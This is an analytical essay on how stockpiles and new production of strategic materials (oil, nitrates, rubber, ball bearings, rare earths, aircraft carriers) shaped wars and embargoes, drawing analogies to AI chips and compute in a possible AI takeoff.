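Germany had 440,000 tons of aviation fuel at the end of 1943, about three months' supply at that year's rate of use, according to Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*. By cutting fuel use severely, it made its reserves last about six months after the bombing began. The air force cut pilot training, which it had already shortened. In December 1944 the army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, counting on capturing Allied stocks. It did not capture them, and many tank units ran out.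 Early in 1945 Germany massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks had no petrol, so the Soviets overran them.

Germany could disperse its aircraft factories, but its synthetic fuel plants were too large and complex for that. The country put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and underground plants. At Leuna, several thousand workers restored partial production ten days after the first raid. But over a year, 22 attacks dropped 18,000 tons of bombs on the plant, and its output averaged 9% of capacity. Germany's aviation fuel output fell to 5,000 tons in September 1944. That month the German air force accepted 3,375 new fighters, more than in any other month of the war, but only a minority appeared in combat. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey could not establish what happened to the rest. It lists lack of fuel as one possible explanation,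 along with lack of pilots, losses on the ground and inflated statistics.

The British had seen oil as an attractive target since 1940. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) explains that they could not hit anything smaller than a town at night and that German fighters shot down too many bombers by day. Daylight raids became practical in 1944, when long-range fighters could escort the bombers, but accuracy was still poor. Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* reports that the Allies dropped about 209,000 tons of bombs on oil targets and that only about 15% hit what the crews were aiming at. The 209,000 tons made up less than a tenth of all the bombs the Allies dropped in Europe.

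Production was therefore decisive for Germany, though its stocks delayed the effect of lost production by about half a year. Fear of shortages also shaped German policy well before the bombing. Harrison and Voth argue that the memory of the First World War blockade pushed Hitler's government towards self-sufficiency and then conquest in the east, mainly for food. Like Japan, Germany attacked a much larger country partly to avoid depending on supplies that its enemies could cut off.

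### Did oil win the war for the Allies?

The United States produced 60% to 67% of the world's oil in every year of the war. Its wells met the country's own needs and supplied 70% of the oil the Allies used, and its refineries made 86% of Allied aviation fuel. In 1944 it exported 61 million barrels of aviation fuel, about three times what Germany could make in a year at its 1943 peak. It also improved the fuel, and the grade that became standard for Allied aircraft gave an engine 30% more power than the pure compound that defines 100 octane.

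Goralski and Freeburg claim in their subtitle that fuel meant victory or defeat. There is a lot of evidence for this late in the war, when German tanks and Japanese ships repeatedly stood still for lack of fuel. A shortage of oil also limited what both countries could attempt earlier. In 1942 Hitler sent armies towards the Soviet oilfields in the Caucasus, a campaign that ended in disaster at Stalingrad.

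The case for industrial output rests largely on the order of events. German fuel production was still rising when the Soviet army won at Stalingrad in early 1943. In the air, Harrison and Voth describe a war of attrition in which both sides lost about 40,000 aircraft and the Allies could replace theirs more easily. By 1944 about 30% of German fighter pilots were dying each month, and their replacements had too little training to survive. The Bombing Survey judged that the German air force was no longer an effective opponent by that spring, before the main attacks on oil began. The Allies needed this victory in the air to bomb the fuel plants by day.

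Industrial output explains more of the Allied victory than oil does. A shortage of oil made the German and Japanese collapse faster and more complete, but the Allies first had to build the bombers and submarines that caused the shortage. Abundant American crude would have been of little use without the industry to refine and transport it. In 1942 the Allies expected to need 20 million barrels of aviation fuel but had refineries for only 9 million. The US government spent over $1 billion on aviation fuel plants. New refineries that should have taken 16 months often took nearly two years, but the war lasted long enough for them to matter.

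The same difference in industrial strength was visible in tanker fleets. The United States lost 123 tankers at sea between 1939 and 1945 and added 726. Japan had no more than about 63 on any date that Goralski and Freeburg list. The Allies could withstand even large mistakes. When Japan occupied two Alaskan islands in 1942, the US Army began a pipeline from a remote Canadian oilfield to supply Alaska. The pipeline and its refinery cost $134 million, opened after the Japanese had left, and could process only 3,000 barrels a day.

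The United States also had a large reserve in the oil its civilians used, which it could divert to the military. The armed forces took 1% of the oil Americans used in 1940 and 29% in 1945, so civilians still used most of it at the end of the war. Japan had no such reserve, because it had stopped almost all civilian use of petrol before Pearl Harbor. The American AI chips that now run advertising and social media are a similar reserve, because their owners could switch them to AI research.

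The United States was the largest producer, refiner, shipper and user of oil, so its victory cannot show which of these mattered most. Britain is the better test because it had almost no wells. It did have reliable overseas suppliers and, in 1939, a tanker fleet nearly as large as the American one. Secure transport and the ability to use the oil made up for its lack of domestic production.

### The 1973 embargo

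On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Ten days later the oil producers of the Persian Gulf raised their official price by about 70%, to just over $5 a barrel, and the next day the Arab producers agreed to cut output by at least 5% a month until Israel left the territory it had occupied in 1967. President Nixon then asked Congress for $2.2 billion in military aid to Israel. In response the Arab producers banned all oil sales to the United States, and soon to the Netherlands too. They later extended the ban to Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa.

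In 1973, Arab oil producers banned sales to certain countries and separately cut total supply. The ban by itself had little effect because oil companies sent cargoes from Iran, Nigeria, Venezuela and other non-Arab producers to the banned countries and sent Arab oil to everyone else. Refineries can generally switch from one country's crude to another's, so the shortage spread fairly evenly. The United States and the Netherlands, both under the ban, did not fare much worse than countries the Arab producers considered friendly.

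The cut in output, however, affected every buyer. At its deepest, in December, it removed a little under a tenth of the oil available outside the communist countries. Buyers who feared worse shortages bid against each other for what was left. On 1 January 1974 the official price rose to $11.65, almost four times what it had been at the start of October. American price controls and rationing rules made the shortage worse, and drivers queued for hours at filling stations.

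The failed Arab oil embargo of 1967 shows how much spare production capacity mattered. Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States, Britain and West Germany that June, but the ban collapsed by September. American wells were then running below capacity, so the United States could pump more to make up part of the loss. American output peaked in 1970, and by 1973 the country had no spare capacity. Iran raised its output during the 1973 crisis, but not by nearly enough to cover the shortfall.

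The Arab producers got part of what they wanted politically. In November 1973 the members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation of the land it had taken in 1967, and Japan, which imported almost all its oil, moved towards the Arab position. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, pressed for agreements to separate the armies, and Israel pulled back from the Suez Canal under the first of them in January 1974. The producers lifted the ban on oil exports to the United States in March. But Israel still held most of the land it had taken in 1967, and the United States continued to arm it.

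The producers gained much more in money than in territory, until their customers adapted. Importing countries agreed to hold emergency stocks. France built nuclear power stations, carmakers built more efficient cars, and oil companies opened expensive fields in Alaska and the North Sea. By 1985 OPEC, the main exporters' cartel, was selling roughly half as much oil as in 1973, and in 1986 the price collapsed. The customers' measures worked, but they took about ten years, whereas the ban on the United States had lasted five months.

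The lack of spare production capacity outside the Arab countries decided the outcome in 1973. Transport favoured the buyers, because the companies that controlled the tankers could redirect them.

### How far chips resemble oil

In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) prefer the comparison with oil to the more common one with nuclear technology, partly because private companies develop chips and AI and sell them for a wide range of uses. Governments mostly dealt with oil by regulating a market, and they want similar policies for chips, including domestic rules to keep supply reliable and international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials. The oil comparison fits the everyday business of chips better than the history of uranium does, since there was never a private market in bomb material.

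The comparison between oil and chips is weakest on how easily buyers can switch suppliers. The 1973 ban on selling oil to certain countries failed because one supplier's crude is much like another's. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has few alternatives, and most of them are made in the same factories in Taiwan. American export controls, like the 1973 ban, target certain buyers without reducing total output, but they have a better chance of working, provided that buyers cannot get the same chips through a third country.

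Grunewald and Manheim disagreed about how concentrated the oil industry had been. Grunewald said no oil company had ever dominated its market as TSMC and ASML dominate theirs. Manheim thought Standard Oil in the late nineteenth century and the seven large Western oil companies of the 1950s came fairly close. He also pointed out that those seven existed before the war and were all on the Allied side. China has begun to build a rival chip industry, so the United States may not have the same advantage for long.

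CSIS raises the different objection that whoever controls an oil-producing area can shut off its oil, while compute depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, and no single country controls all of these. Yacoubian and Zabin think this makes an embargo like the one in 1973 harder to carry out, though each chokepoint still gives someone a more limited way to disrupt supply. Japan's wartime experience suggests that a chokepoint can be hard to recognise in advance, since American planners thought Japan's was refining when it was shipping.

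Unlike oil, compute can also be delivered by cable. A user in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia and receive the results within seconds, so a navy cannot blockade compute by sinking ships. Undersea cables are vulnerable too, and cuts to four of them in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. But an owner whose chips and researchers are in the same country can keep working without undersea cables.

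The last difference is that a chip can run for years, whereas an engine burns its fuel once. Japan's oil reserve shrank every day after its supply stopped, and its leaders could work out roughly when it would run out. A country cut off from new chips keeps the computing power it has, and only its share falls as other countries install more. That gives it less reason to fight at once than Japan had in 1941. In a fast takeoff, however, a falling share might seem just as urgent. A government that expected to be permanently behind within a year or two could decide, as Japan's leaders did, that its position would never be better.

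## Nitrates, rubber, ball bearings and rare earths

Lack of oil crippled Germany and Japan, but most attempts to starve an enemy of a vital material have achieved less than their planners expected. The American economist Mancur Olson tried to explain why in two works from the early 1960s, one on the bombing of Germany and one on Britain's wartime food supply. He argued that no good is essential in itself, because it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". For example, a country that loses some of its wheat will give up cake before it gives up bread.

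Allied planners, by contrast, used some methods that assumed fixed proportions between inputs and output, according to a commentary on the economics website VoxEU. Under that assumption, losing a tenth of the ball bearings would mean losing a tenth of the aircraft, which amounts to an elasticity of substitution of zero. Olson objected that such models predict a crippling blow only because they assume substitution is impossible.

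Suppose, for example, that essential uses take 40% of a country's supply of some good, and the other 60% goes to uses it could drop. If an enemy destroys half the supply, the country can still meet its essential needs, provided the rest reaches the right users, but destroying 80% would leave the essential uses with only half of what they need.

Olson's argument therefore holds only if the economy is rich enough to have many inessential uses for its resources, markets or officials can move goods and workers quickly, and the loss is partial. Olson thought that a dollar's worth of food was worth about as much to a country at war as a dollar's worth of anything else, but this applies to the next dollar's worth and fails when nearly all the food is gone. He accepted these limits and gave German synthetic fuel in 1944 and 1945 as a case where substitutes ran out.

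Britain met the conditions. Before the Second World War it imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942 it was importing food at half the rate of the war's first months, yet Britons ate about as many calories as before. Some poorer countries that had grown nearly all their own food struggled to feed their people.

### Nitrates, 1914 to 1918

First World War explosives required nitric acid, which chemists made mainly from Chilean saltpetre, a mined nitrate that farmers also used as fertiliser. Germany bought about a third of Chile's exports in 1913, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort* (Travis, 2015) cites a German estimate that the country used 222,500 tons of nitrogen that year. Chile supplied 116,000 tons and the new Haber–Bosch process only 4,000.

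The British navy ended Germany's direct supply of saltpetre on 8 December 1914, when it destroyed a German squadron near the Falkland Islands. The German army had captured more than 20,000 tons of saltpetre at Antwerp, but explosives makers needed about that much in November alone.

The Haber–Bosch process makes ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction turns four volumes of gas into two, so high pressure favours ammonia. It also gives off heat, so a low temperature would favour ammonia too, but then the reaction hardly runs. The chemist Fritz Haber settled on about 600°C and 200 times normal air pressure, with a catalyst to speed up the reaction. He calculated that even these conditions would turn only about 8% of the gas into ammonia, so his apparatus drew off the ammonia and sent the remaining gas through again.

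The German company BASF had sought a way to capture nitrogen since about 1900 and adopted Haber's method in 1909. His best catalyst was osmium, a metal so rare that BASF's first purchase of 100 grams was probably most of the world's supply. Its chemists ran more than two thousand tests before settling on treated iron. Hydrogen also seeped into the steel reactors and made them so brittle that they burst. In 1911 the engineer Carl Bosch solved this with a soft iron lining and small holes in the outer wall, which let the hydrogen escape. BASF's factory at Oppau began production in September 1913, fifteen months before the blockade was complete.

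Explosives makers still needed a way to turn ammonia into nitric acid. A plant in the Ruhr had been doing this since 1908 by passing ammonia and air over platinum, but most platinum came from Russia. BASF's chemists found iron-based catalysts instead, and in October 1914 Bosch promised the army a supply by the following spring. The government contributed six million marks. BASF began making concentrated acid in May 1915, five months after the Falklands battle.

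German factories also had a second substitute. They could heat calcium carbide in nitrogen to make calcium cyanamide, which gives off ammonia when treated with steam. This took a great deal of electricity, but the equipment was simpler and the industry already existed. Travis finds that German munitions relied heavily on cyanamide in the first years of the war, while BASF expanded its own process:

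| Date | Ammonia, tons a day | Nitrogen at that rate, as a share of Chile's supply in 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| September 1913 | 20 | 5% |
| January 1916 | 80 | 21% |
| Start of 1917 | 250 | 65% |
| End of the war | 650 | 168% |

Most of the final increase came from a second factory, at Leuna, which made its first deliveries in April 1917. Haber–Bosch ammonia alone therefore took more than 28 months to replace what Chile had supplied. The army did not have to wait that long, because it took nitrogen that would otherwise have gone to farmers. This is the kind of reallocation Olson described, though it left a hungry country with less food.

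Harold Hartley, who reported on German chemical factories for a British mission in 1919, thought Germany probably could not have fought on after 1916 without the Haber process. Travis's *Concentrated Nitric Acid and Expansion of the Nitrogen Industry* (2015) also quotes Victor Lefebure, who put the date at summer 1915. Hartley's date is easier to believe, because BASF had barely begun to make nitric acid by that summer, and Lefebure worked for a British dye company that stood to gain from fear of its German rivals.

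Partington and Parker (1922), in *The Nitrogen Industry*, attribute Germany's speed to the "laborious and costly experimental research" it had done shortly before the war. The United States had not done such research, and the plant its government built at Sheffield, Alabama, to use a modified Haber process failed. In 1920 a trade journal predicted that development would take until 1924 and that the plant would need another $20 million. The American government could pay for a plant, but it lacked the experience of BASF's engineers, who had spent years learning how to keep the reactors from bursting.

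### Rubber, 1942 to 1945

In early 1942 Japan conquered most of Southeast Asia and cut the United States off from 97% of its natural rubber. Field (2026) argues in *The World War II US Rubber Famine* that the country had fewer alternatives to rubber than to any other input. About 70% of its rubber went into tyres, which had no satisfactory replacement. The American stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 long tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

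The United States could make synthetic rubber from two chemicals, butadiene and styrene. The German company IG Farben had developed this rubber before the war under the name Buna-S, and Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired the American rights. The Americans therefore began with a known product but hardly any factories to make it.

They could have started sooner. By November 1940 officials were planning a synthetic rubber industry along lines Standard Oil had proposed. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, cancelled the plan in February 1941 because he did not want to spend public money on "expensive plants" without an emergency. He then offered to fund four small demonstration plants, but no butadiene production, which later took about half of the government's investment.

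PSLC, an educational site on plastics and rubber, gives the output of the main type of synthetic rubber:

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons | 3,721 | 182,259 | 670,268 | 756,042 |

Butadiene was the main cause of delay. Oil companies wanted to make it from petroleum, but the government also built plants that used alcohol. Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026) quotes Field's finding that the three big alcohol plants all opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity. The three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944 and produced less than their rated capacity. If the government had backed only the petroleum method, most of the synthetic rubber would have arrived about a year later.

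The programme's 51 plants cost about $700 million. American Affairs equates this to a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project and describes the programme as one of the most successful industrial policies in American history. Field, who is much less impressed by the result, adds running costs of about $2 million a day, which over two years bring the total to slightly more than the cost of the Manhattan Project.

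In 1944, about two years after the Allies lost Southeast Asia, synthetic rubber output exceeded four-fifths of all the rubber the country had used in 1941. But manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber in almost every product, and could not use synthetic rubber at all in some. By the end of 1944 only 94,000 long tons of natural rubber remained. Field calculates that the country would have run out that year without rubber from Ceylon, which the Allies still held, and that even with it, the country would have run out if the war had lasted into 1946.

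Americans also used less rubber. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, recommended rationing petrol nationwide, mainly to save tyres. A third option, growing a rubber-bearing desert shrub called guayule, came to little because Congress did not fund it until 1942 and the plants needed years to mature. Substitution kept the American army moving, but the country still depended on natural rubber.

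### Ball bearings, 1943 and 1944

Ball bearings reduce friction between moving parts, and the German aircraft industry alone used 2.4 million of them a month. Air Force Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010) reports that five plants in the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made nearly two-thirds of Germany's supply. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey put the share at about half. American planners thought that destroying these plants would stop much of Germany's arms production. Arthur Harris, who commanded the British bombers, dismissed such choices as "panacea targets".

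On 17 August 1943 about 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and 36 did not return. The town's bearing output in September was 35% of its pre-raid level. If Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings, the country lost about a third of its supply. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and did not come back for four months.

The Survey's investigators found no measurable effect on essential war production. They gave several reasons:

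- German manufacturers had substantial stocks of bearings.
- Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. Olson noted that many machines had never needed ball bearings, because plain ones worked just as well.
- The bombs wrecked factory buildings but did much less harm to the machine tools inside.
- The government gave one official almost unlimited power to requisition workers and materials, and he spread production over many smaller sites.

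By the autumn of 1944, a little over a year after the first raid, Germany was making as many bearings as before. Weapons production was effectively not delayed, because stocks and redesign covered the shortage. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, recalled in Outlook India's *Corporate Power* that attacks on targets like these had been "sadly useless".

Germany's economy also had unusually large spare capacity. Much of its industry worked a single shift, and factories had more machinery than they used. A country already using its full capacity would have found the loss harder to absorb.

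Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, thought bombing the ball bearing plants was a sound idea and the Allies had given up too soon. He wrote in his memoirs that continued raids would have seriously weakened arms production within two months and halted it within four. Speer had good information, but nobody can test his estimate, and he may have underestimated how many more ball bearings engineers could have replaced with plain bearings. The repeated attacks on synthetic fuel plants in 1944 support his point about persistence, though Germany could not disperse those plants as it did its bearing production.

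### Rare earths, 2010 and 2025

The rare earths are seventeen metals, most of them fairly common in the earth's crust. Neodymium goes into the strongest permanent magnets, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep those magnets working when they get hot. Electric cars, wind turbines and guided missiles use these magnets.

Mines outside China could supply much more ore, but separating the metals is the difficult step. An ore contains many rare earths, which behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with an oily liquid that absorbs one metal slightly more readily than another. Each pass separates the metals only slightly, so the refinery repeats it through hundreds of tanks. The process produces toxic and sometimes radioactive waste, and operators need years of experience to run it well.

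China mines more than half of the world's rare earths, but it refines about 90% of them and makes a similar share of rare-earth magnets. Until the spring of 2025, a mine in California sent much of its output to China for refining, so the mine gave the United States little protection.

China first appeared to use this position in September 2010, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands. Shipments of rare earths to Japan largely stopped for about two months, though Beijing denied ordering a ban. Japan soon released the captain, but it was under other diplomatic pressure too. China had also cut its worldwide export quota for the year by about 40%, and by mid-2011 some prices had risen more than tenfold.

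The high prices then prompted many of the adjustments that Olson's argument would predict. Glassmakers recycled their polishing powder, magnet makers used less dysprosium, and smugglers took rare earths out of China. Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian company whose refinery in Malaysia began production in early 2013, about 29 months after the shipments to Japan stopped. Prices had collapsed by then, and China abolished its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. The collapse also bankrupted the American company that had reopened the California mine. A supplier that relaxes its controls can make the alternatives those controls encouraged unprofitable, which keeps buyers dependent on it.

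China's second attempt achieved much more. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had too few magnets. That summer China agreed to issue licences faster, and the United States lifted recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China.

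In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, including on some foreign products that contain tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later the two presidents agreed a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the licences it had introduced in April. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had used its control over rare earths to loosen American export controls, including some that affect chips.

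Magnets make up a tiny part of a car's cost, and carmakers could in principle have saved them for essential parts rather than seat-adjustment motors. But carmakers bought finished components from hundreds of suppliers, held little stock, and could not redesign a motor in a few weeks. The reallocation Olson described would have taken longer than the political crisis lasted.

Replacement has been slow even with government money. In May 2025 Lynas produced separated dysprosium in Malaysia, becoming the first company outside China to do so commercially. In July the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which now owns the California mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price to protect it from the cheap Chinese supply that had bankrupted the mine's previous owner. The company planned to open a second magnet factory in 2028, raising its capacity to 10,000 tons a year, a few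 per cent of China's output. On that schedule, in December 2026 the United States was still more than a year from a large domestic supply, and would wait at least 33 months in all.

### How long replacement took

The answer for each case depends on which uses count:

| Case | Supply lost | Months until the most urgent users could manage | Months until supply largely recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrates, Germany | December 1914 | about 5 | more than 28 from Haber–Bosch alone |
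| Rubber, United States | April 1942 | none, while stocks lasted | about 24, and never complete |
| Ball bearings, Germany | August 1943 | none | about 13 |
| Rare earths, Japan | September 2010 | about 2, when shipments resumed | about 29 for the new refinery |
| Rare earths, United States | April 2025 | 2 to 3, after a deal with China | at least 33, on 2025 plans |

Stockpiles and redesign helped users with urgent needs first, while new factories took one to three years. In both rare-earth cases, the quick relief came from China, which could withdraw it.

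These figures also exclude the time spent on research. BASF had worked on nitrogen for about fourteen years before the blockade, and IG Farben had developed its synthetic rubber long before Pearl Harbor. The months in the table mostly measure how long it took to expand production of things engineers already knew how to make. When they did not already know how, as in Alabama, the war ended before they worked it out.

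An 18-month takeoff would have given Germany enough time to start making nitric acid from ammonia and to restore its output of bearings. The American rubber programme would have needed longer, because it still lacked its largest petroleum plants in October 1943, eighteen months after the cut-off.

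## Existing stocks against new production in the historical cases

In contests that lasted a year or more, the side that could make more of the scarce input, or a substitute for it, usually did better. Existing stocks mattered more in contests of a few months, because they let a country carry on without having to bargain with whoever still produced the material. Owning the mine or the well seldom gave a country much influence. Chile, the Belgian Congo and Venezuela supplied vital materials but had little say in how the wars ended, because other countries processed, shipped and used those materials.

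### Why fuel and ore are imperfect tests

Engines burn fuel, so production is bound to matter more than stocks in any war that outlasts the reserve. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, call oil a "critical flow input" and note that countries use too much of it to stockpile it easily. They contrast such inputs with finished technologies like nuclear weapons, which a state doesn't have to keep buying.

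Uranium ore can be stockpiled, but a country with ten times the ore needed for a first bomb does not build that bomb ten times sooner.

An AI chip works for years, and twice as many chips do roughly twice as much computing. Chips are therefore more like machine tools or warships than oil, which can be burned only once. The closest historical parallel is probably the aircraft carrier, which took years to build and could fight repeatedly. The main difference is that an enemy can sink a carrier, whereas a chip owner in peacetime keeps its chips and loses only its share of total computing power as others install more.

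### Aircraft carriers in the Pacific

When the Pacific war began in December 1941, Japan had six large carriers and three or four smaller ones. The United States had seven large carriers, according to Cox's US Navy history *H-005-2* (2017), but only three were in the Pacific, and the navy thought one of the others unfit to fight the Japanese. Japan also used its large carriers together. In *The “American Way of War” and the U.S. War with Japan 1941-45*, Wawro estimates that the six could put 412 aircraft in the air at once, compared with 60 to 90 for an American task force.

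Japan used this fleet to attack Pearl Harbor and cover its conquests in Southeast Asia. The table counts large carriers in all oceans, based on Cox's account and the dates new ships entered service.

| Large carriers | December 1941 | After Midway, June 1942 | End of October 1942 | Early June 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 7 | 5 | 3 | 13 |

Japan lost its superiority before any new American carrier arrived. At the Battle of Midway, in June 1942, three American carriers faced four Japanese ones. The Americans sank all four and lost one. They lost two more that autumn, and over 1942 as a whole each side lost four large carriers.

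The United States replaced them with many more new carriers than Japan did. The Essex, the first of a new American class, entered service on 31 December 1942 and first fought on 31 August 1943, almost 21 months after Pearl Harbor. By December 1943 the United States had added seven ships of this class and nine light carriers, while Japan had added two converted light carriers, according to *The Japanese Carrier Force in WWII (1941-1945)* (2019). The Taiho was the only new large Japanese carrier to reach a battle, and an American submarine sank it three months after delivery.

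Construction times explain part of the gap:

| Carrier | Construction began | Entered service | Months, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essex (US) | April 1941 | December 1942 | 20 |
| Lexington (US) | July 1941 | February 1943 | 19 |
| Taiho (Japan) | July 1941 | March 1944 | 32 |
| Hornet (US) | August 1942 | November 1943 | 16 |

Before the war, American yards took three to four years to build a carrier. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *Essex-Class Aircraft Carriers*, attribute the faster wartime pace to two decades of trial and error with earlier designs. The navy also skipped some of the usual sea trials and corrected faults after the ships had been in combat.

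Japan had less capacity as well as slower yards. According to Whitman, Japan began one large carrier in 1941 and the United States began five. Japan planned many more after Midway, but according to MacDonald's *The End of the ‘Bokubokan’ in WW II* (1963), material shortages stopped work on three that were 60% to 80% complete.

The timing of the American orders mattered as much as the speed of the shipyards. The navy had ordered the first eleven Essex-class carriers by September 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor. None of the Essex-class ships it ordered after Pearl Harbor entered service before August 1944. MacDonald's *The Early Attack Carriers* shows that the nine light carriers entered service sooner because the navy built them on hulls meant for cruisers, some of which it had begun before the war. The United States therefore won the carrier war of 1943 and 1944 mainly with ships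 already on order when the fighting began. The nearest equivalent to those orders in AI is a contract for the output of existing chip factories.

Once new ships began to arrive, the number of large American carriers more than tripled in fourteen months, from three in late October 1942 to ten at the end of 1943. The world's stock of AI compute grew at a similar rate in 2025, although the carrier count started from an unusually low point.

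### If the war had lasted six months

Japan's leaders knew that waiting would weaken their position. *The Decision for War*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, explains that they planned a quick, limited war in which they would seize Southeast Asia and defend it so strongly that the Allies would rather settle than fight a long campaign. The Japanese navy feared that by March 1942 American naval growth would make even the opening attacks too dangerous. Admiral Harold Stark, who headed the US Navy, later recalled warning the Japanese ambassador that the United States, unlike Japan, would make up its losses.

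If Japan and the United States had made peace at the end of May 1942, just before Midway, Japan would have kept all six of its large carriers and the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia. The Essex was still two months from its launch, so American shipyards would have affected the result only through the ships that negotiators expected them to build.

That expectation gave Washington a strong reason to refuse. A government that will have ten more large carriers within two years does better by waiting, and Japan could not stop the work because its carriers could not threaten shipyards on the American east coast. The attack on Pearl Harbor also united the American public behind the war. The official history suggests that Americans might have been more willing to negotiate if Japan had bypassed American territory. CIMSEC's *Re-Envisioned Pacific* argues that Japan could also have improved its chances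 of a settlement by conserving its aircraft and merchant ships.

Even a Japanese victory at Midway might only have delayed the outcome. If Japan had sunk all three American carriers there and lost none, it would have had six large carriers to the Americans' three. With no further losses, new ships would have put the United States ahead again by late May 1943, though getting them into battle would have taken some months more.

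The length of the Pacific war was therefore partly an American choice. A rival that is behind in an AI takeoff may not have that choice, because the leader's AI would keep improving itself in the meantime, whereas Japan's carriers could not build more carriers.

### The cases side by side

In the table, the holder is whoever had a usable stock when the contest began. Replacement time is how long the side that was short or behind needed to get a new supply or a substitute.

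| Input | Holder | Main producer | Length of contest | Replacement time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrates, 1914–18 | Germany, very little | Chile | 47 months | 5 months for explosives, over 28 in full | Germany made its own but lost the war |
| Oil, Japan, 1941–45 | Japan, under 2 years' use | United States | 44 months | never | Japan ran short and lost |
| Carriers, 1941–45 | Japan, in the Pacific | United States | 44 months | 21 months | Japan won early, the United States won the war |
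| Rubber, 1942–45 | United States, under 10 months' use | Southeast Asia, under Japan | 40 months | about 24 months, never complete | The American army kept moving |
| Ball bearings, 1943–45 | Germany | Germany | 21 months | about 13 months | Little effect on weapons output |
| Aviation fuel, Germany, 1944–45 | Germany, about 6 months' use | United States | 12 months | never | German forces ran out |
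| Uranium, 1945–49 | United States | Belgian Congo, under contract to the US and Britain | 48 months | under 24 months for the ore | The Soviet Union built a bomb |
| Oil, 1973–74 | Importers | Arab states | 5 months | about 10 years | Higher prices, some political concessions |
| Rare earths, Japan, 2010 | Japan, little | China | 2 months | about 29 months | Japan released the captain, partly for other reasons |
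| Rare earths, US, 2025 | United States, little | China | 7 months | at least 33 months | Washington eased some export controls |

The table suggests that existing stocks decide the outcome when the contest is shorter than the replacement time, and that new production decides it otherwise. In the cases of nitrates, carriers, rubber, ball bearings and uranium, the contest outlasted the replacement time, and the side that began short or behind largely made up the difference.

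The first half of the rule fits the cases less well. In the other five, nobody could replace the input in time, yet existing stocks decided none of them. Japan and Germany used up their fuel reserves before the war ended. In 1973, 2010 and 2025, the buyers had too little in stock to wait, so the existing producer had the advantage.

The rule therefore needs a third quantity, how long the stock lasts. A holder is safe if its stock outlasts the contest. If the stock runs out first, the holder depends on existing producers until it has a replacement. The United States nearly ran out of rubber, but got through with rationing and supplies from Ceylon.

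By this measure, chips favour the holder. They last three to six years, while a new factory takes two to five years to build and the AI Futures Project expects takeoff to last 18 months. But chips that still work can become a small part of the world's total, as the share formula showed. Japan's navy had the same problem in 1943, when its surviving carriers still worked but American yards were launching several new ones for each of them. For durable goods, the relevant replacement time is how long existing yards or factories need to produce more than the existing stock. For the American stock of chips, that would be at least five months.

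Two cases still fit the rule poorly. At Midway the side with fewer carriers won, so a larger stock does not guarantee victory in a short contest. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave the United States little control over Soviet policy. The rule can predict who will have the input, but the outcome also depends on how well the holder uses it.

### Three kinds of strategic asset

Ding and Dafoe offer a theory that helps to explain why the cases differ. They ask when an asset deserves the attention of a government's leaders and answer with a product of three factors:

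strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

An externality is a cost or benefit that a buyer or seller ignores because it falls on someone else. Nationalization here means how far the effect helps or harms one country rather than its rivals. The factors multiply, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. A machine gun is important to an army, but almost any country can make or buy one, so it doesn't need a president's attention.

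They describe three kinds of externality:

- **Cumulative:** early investment makes it hard for others to enter, through experience, scale or high fixed costs. Aircraft engines are their example.
- **Infrastructure:** the asset raises performance across an economy or an army, so no single firm or service captures the full benefit. Railways did this for the American economy.
- **Dependency:** the good has few substitutes, and someone could cut off the supply. Nitrates between 1914 and 1918 were such a good.

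Nitrates, rubber and rare earths created dependency, which lasts only until buyers find a substitute or a new supplier. Ding and Dafoe think uranium may have created dependency for some countries, but not a cumulative advantage, since buying ore did not make it harder for others to find their own. Aircraft carriers are a much better example of cumulative advantage, because American shipyards had twenty years of experience with the design, which Japan could not acquire by seizing raw materials.

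The holder of an infrastructure asset can waste it, as Germany did with radar at the start of the Second World War. Germany had better radar than Britain, but its navy had not shared its radar work with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off. Britain got far more from its radar because it had built it into a single air defence system.

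Ding and Dafoe find all three kinds in chips. Few firms can afford a leading factory or match its accumulated experience, many industries benefit from better chips, and most countries depend on a handful of suppliers. By these definitions, a chip factory is mainly a cumulative asset for its owner and a dependency for everyone else. Installed chips reduce dependency because they keep working after the supplier stops selling.

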